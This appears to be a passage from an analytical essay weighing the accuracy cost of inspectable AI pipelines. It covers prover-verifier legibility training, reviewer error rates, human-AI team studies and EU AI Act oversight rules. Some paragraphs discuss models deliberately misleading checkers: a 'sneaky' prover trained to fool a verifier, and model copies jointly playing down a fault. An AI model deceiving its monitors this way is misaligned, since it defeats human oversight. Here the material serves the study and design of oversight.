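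In other cases, a single call with a later check of its answer may be the best choice. With the original error rates, a pipeline whose checker catches half of its errors leaves 91 in 1,000. A single call leaves fewer if a later check catches more than 35 per cent of its 140 errors. If the check catches 60 per cent, 56 errors remain, and the pipeline's checker would have to catch over 69 per cent to do better. This looks achievable for invented facts but less certain for omissions, since the better of the two list-based checks in Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes caught only 36.9 per cent of them.

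A model can also verify the claims in a pipeline's answer afterward, so a fair comparison would give both methods that check. The single call has an advantage only if it starts with fewer errors or if its errors are easier to find this way.

The company could also run both and send any disagreement to an engineer. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 2.5 per cent of questions, and the engineer would still see the cases where their wrong answers differed. But at least one would be wrong on about 30 per cent, so the engineer would have many disagreements to resolve. Two runs of the same model would probably share many mistakes, such as misreading the same ambiguous report.

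### What legibility has cost in accuracy

Making a model's work easier to check can reduce accuracy, even without splitting the input. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) called this cost a "legibility tax" in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, where a legible solution is one whose reasoning is clear and easy to check.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) summarises work in which researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to the summary, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions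 as on less optimised ones. They might have done better on both with more time.

To preserve legibility, the researchers trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover received either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for incorrect ones that did so.

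The next verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick was less likely to work again. The aim was a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution, however persuasive.

By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the prover was more accurate than that model. But it had gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as about 60 per cent for the prover and 80 per cent for the model trained purely for correct answers. If checkers caught 10 per cent of the more accurate model's errors, they would have to catch more than 55 per cent of the prover's for the prover to have fewer uncaught errors. If they caught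 half of the more accurate model's errors, they would have to catch more than 75 per cent of the prover's.

That may overstate the loss of accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover to solve the problem and justify the answer in the same text, which they thought might have limited its accuracy. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its work into a legible justification.

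Kim and Lee tried this with small models on similar arithmetic problems. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier while keeping the same answers. The solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a model trained in roughly the original way. On those figures, translation would be worth the lost accuracy if it improved detection by even a quarter of a percentage point.

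It is less clear whether the translation helped anyone detect errors. The researchers found that the solutions were shorter and better organised, but they did not test this with people. They also acknowledge that the model that scored 22.3 per cent had no separate space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor result.

A translated solution lets a checker judge whether an argument holds, which is usually enough for arithmetic. For the inspection reports, a second call could write a table to support the answer 17, but someone would still have to check the sites it left out, as with citations.

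Later work doesn't point to a fixed trade-off between legibility and accuracy. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's ability and how well its reasoning could be monitored. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ability and monitorability rose together in maths but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. In a 4-billion-parameter model, they moved in opposite directions in maths and together in coding. Training the smaller model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially reduced its performance. These models are too small to predict the trade-off in a current commercial model, but the variation suggests that developers have to measure it for each task.

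### How often does a reviewer improve the answer?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers fix the errors they catch and leave right answers alone. In practice, a reviewer may also change a right answer to a wrong one. If this happens to a share s of the right answers, review changes accuracy by pd − (1 − p)s.

The pipeline is wrong 18.2 per cent of the time, so reviewers who detect half of its errors would add 9.1 points of accuracy if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. They would cancel this gain if they made that mistake on 11.1 per cent of the right answers. If the model were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, making it on about 1 per cent would cancel the gain. A reviewer who improves a weak model's accuracy can therefore reduce a strong model's accuracy while being just as careful.

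Studies of people working with AI suggest this is a risk. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar shortfall of 0.23.

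Results varied widely between the studies behind this average. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that explanations helped the combination beat the better of the two working alone. They call these comparisons exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

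*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. If those people had corrected a third of the AI's errors, they would also have had to change about 18 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones to reach 69 per cent. They may have needed to get better at judging when to intervene more than at spotting mistakes.

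Medical trials show a similar pattern. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study, found that doctors with an AI assistant still scored below the best models working alone, and attributes part of this to good recommendations that the doctors left out. If the doctors had added all the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant. The doctors and the AI therefore made partly different errors, which is necessary for review to work. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two other trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI helped doctors but doctors with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone.

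Most of this evidence concerns people making a judgement with AI advice, which is harder than comparing a row of faults with a report. The inspection company could reduce the risk of reviewers replacing right answers with wrong ones by letting them change a row only if they can point to the passage that contradicts it.

### Reasons to pay more

Catching an error can be worth more than correcting one answer. If the engineer discovers that leaf calls keep missing seals, the company can change the prompt and improve every later batch, as Ought's developers did when they traced missed placebos to a faulty selection step. Ought made a similar argument about AI development as a whole: if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will probably want to supervise the reasoning process in high-stakes uses, but they can switch to systems that allow this only if someone has already learned to build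 them well. Learning how may require accepting some loss of accuracy now. This argument is much weaker for a company that asks a question once.

Accountability can also justify giving up more accuracy. Suppose the company orders repairs at 17 sites and the manager of an eighteenth asks why theirs is not on the list. With the pipeline, the company can show the rows for that site and the reports behind them, whereas with the single call it may have to reread the reports to defend a correct answer. The cost formula doesn't include the benefit of being able to explain a correct answer.

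A model might deliberately mislead its checkers, which is a further reason to give up more accuracy for inspectability. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes may not hold for deliberate deception. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes this point about monitors and recommends tests in which people or models actively try to evade them. If deception made the single call's errors impossible to detect, the threshold for the pipeline in the first example would fall to 23.1 per cent. Each missed error would probably also do more harm.

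But deception could also lower the pipeline's detection rate. Leaf calls that each see one report cannot easily coordinate on a false total, and matching code does not try to deceive anyone, but 200 copies of one model could all play down the same fault without communicating. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler during training and contractors caught fewer of them, although the researchers warn that this part came from a pilot study with design flaws.

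### Reasons to pay less

Developers may be unable to sell a less accurate system, however easy it is to inspect. Customers can compare benchmark scores, but they rarely know how many errors they miss when they check the output themselves. In its 2022 post, Ought observed that early vision and language systems had structured parts and later lost to systems trained end to end. It also thought the leading laboratories were better equipped to optimise results than to collect feedback on reasoning steps.

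This is a good reason to expect companies to underinvest in inspectability, but only a limited reason for any one company to do so. A company that bears the cost of its own missed errors should still prefer the approach with the lower total cost. The argument is stronger for a safety-minded developer, whose system protects nobody if customers choose a rival's. Long inputs may also be an exception to the history Ought described, because splitting the work now improves accuracy on some of them.

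A more direct objection is that inspectability can give false assurance. If people trust an answer more because it comes with 200 readable rows, they may stop looking for other signs that it is wrong. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes how well people can monitor a model's reasoning from whether that reasoning is faithful.

People can also follow bad advice they would have rejected on their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, and experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another study, recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect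 one. Explanations do not necessarily prevent this. In a randomised study that *AI Consilium* cites, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

The decision rule can include false assurance by letting H, the harm from each missed error, differ between the two approaches. In the worked example, the pipeline leaves 91 errors and the single call leaves 126. If each missed error did about 38 per cent more harm after an inspection, because nobody questioned the answer again, the pipeline would lose its advantage even before counting the cost of reviewing.

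### Does European law require visible steps?

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Neither the record-keeping article nor the oversight article requires developers to split a task into steps.

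*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, by helping people identify risks and substantial changes and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people by their faces at a distance, the records must at least show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article does not mention intermediate reasoning steps.

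Oversight is the subject of the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
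- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These people check the same result, which a single model call could produce.

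A provider could probably comply with either design. A single call with good logs, cited evidence and a trained reviewer might meet both articles, while a pipeline might not if its reviewers could not understand the trace. Intermediate outputs can make it easier to notice a malfunction or interpret an answer, so a provider might reasonably keep them, but the legal test is whether people can oversee the system effectively. A provider that planted errors in its outputs and counted how many its reviewers caught would have better evidence of effective oversight than one that only saved every call.
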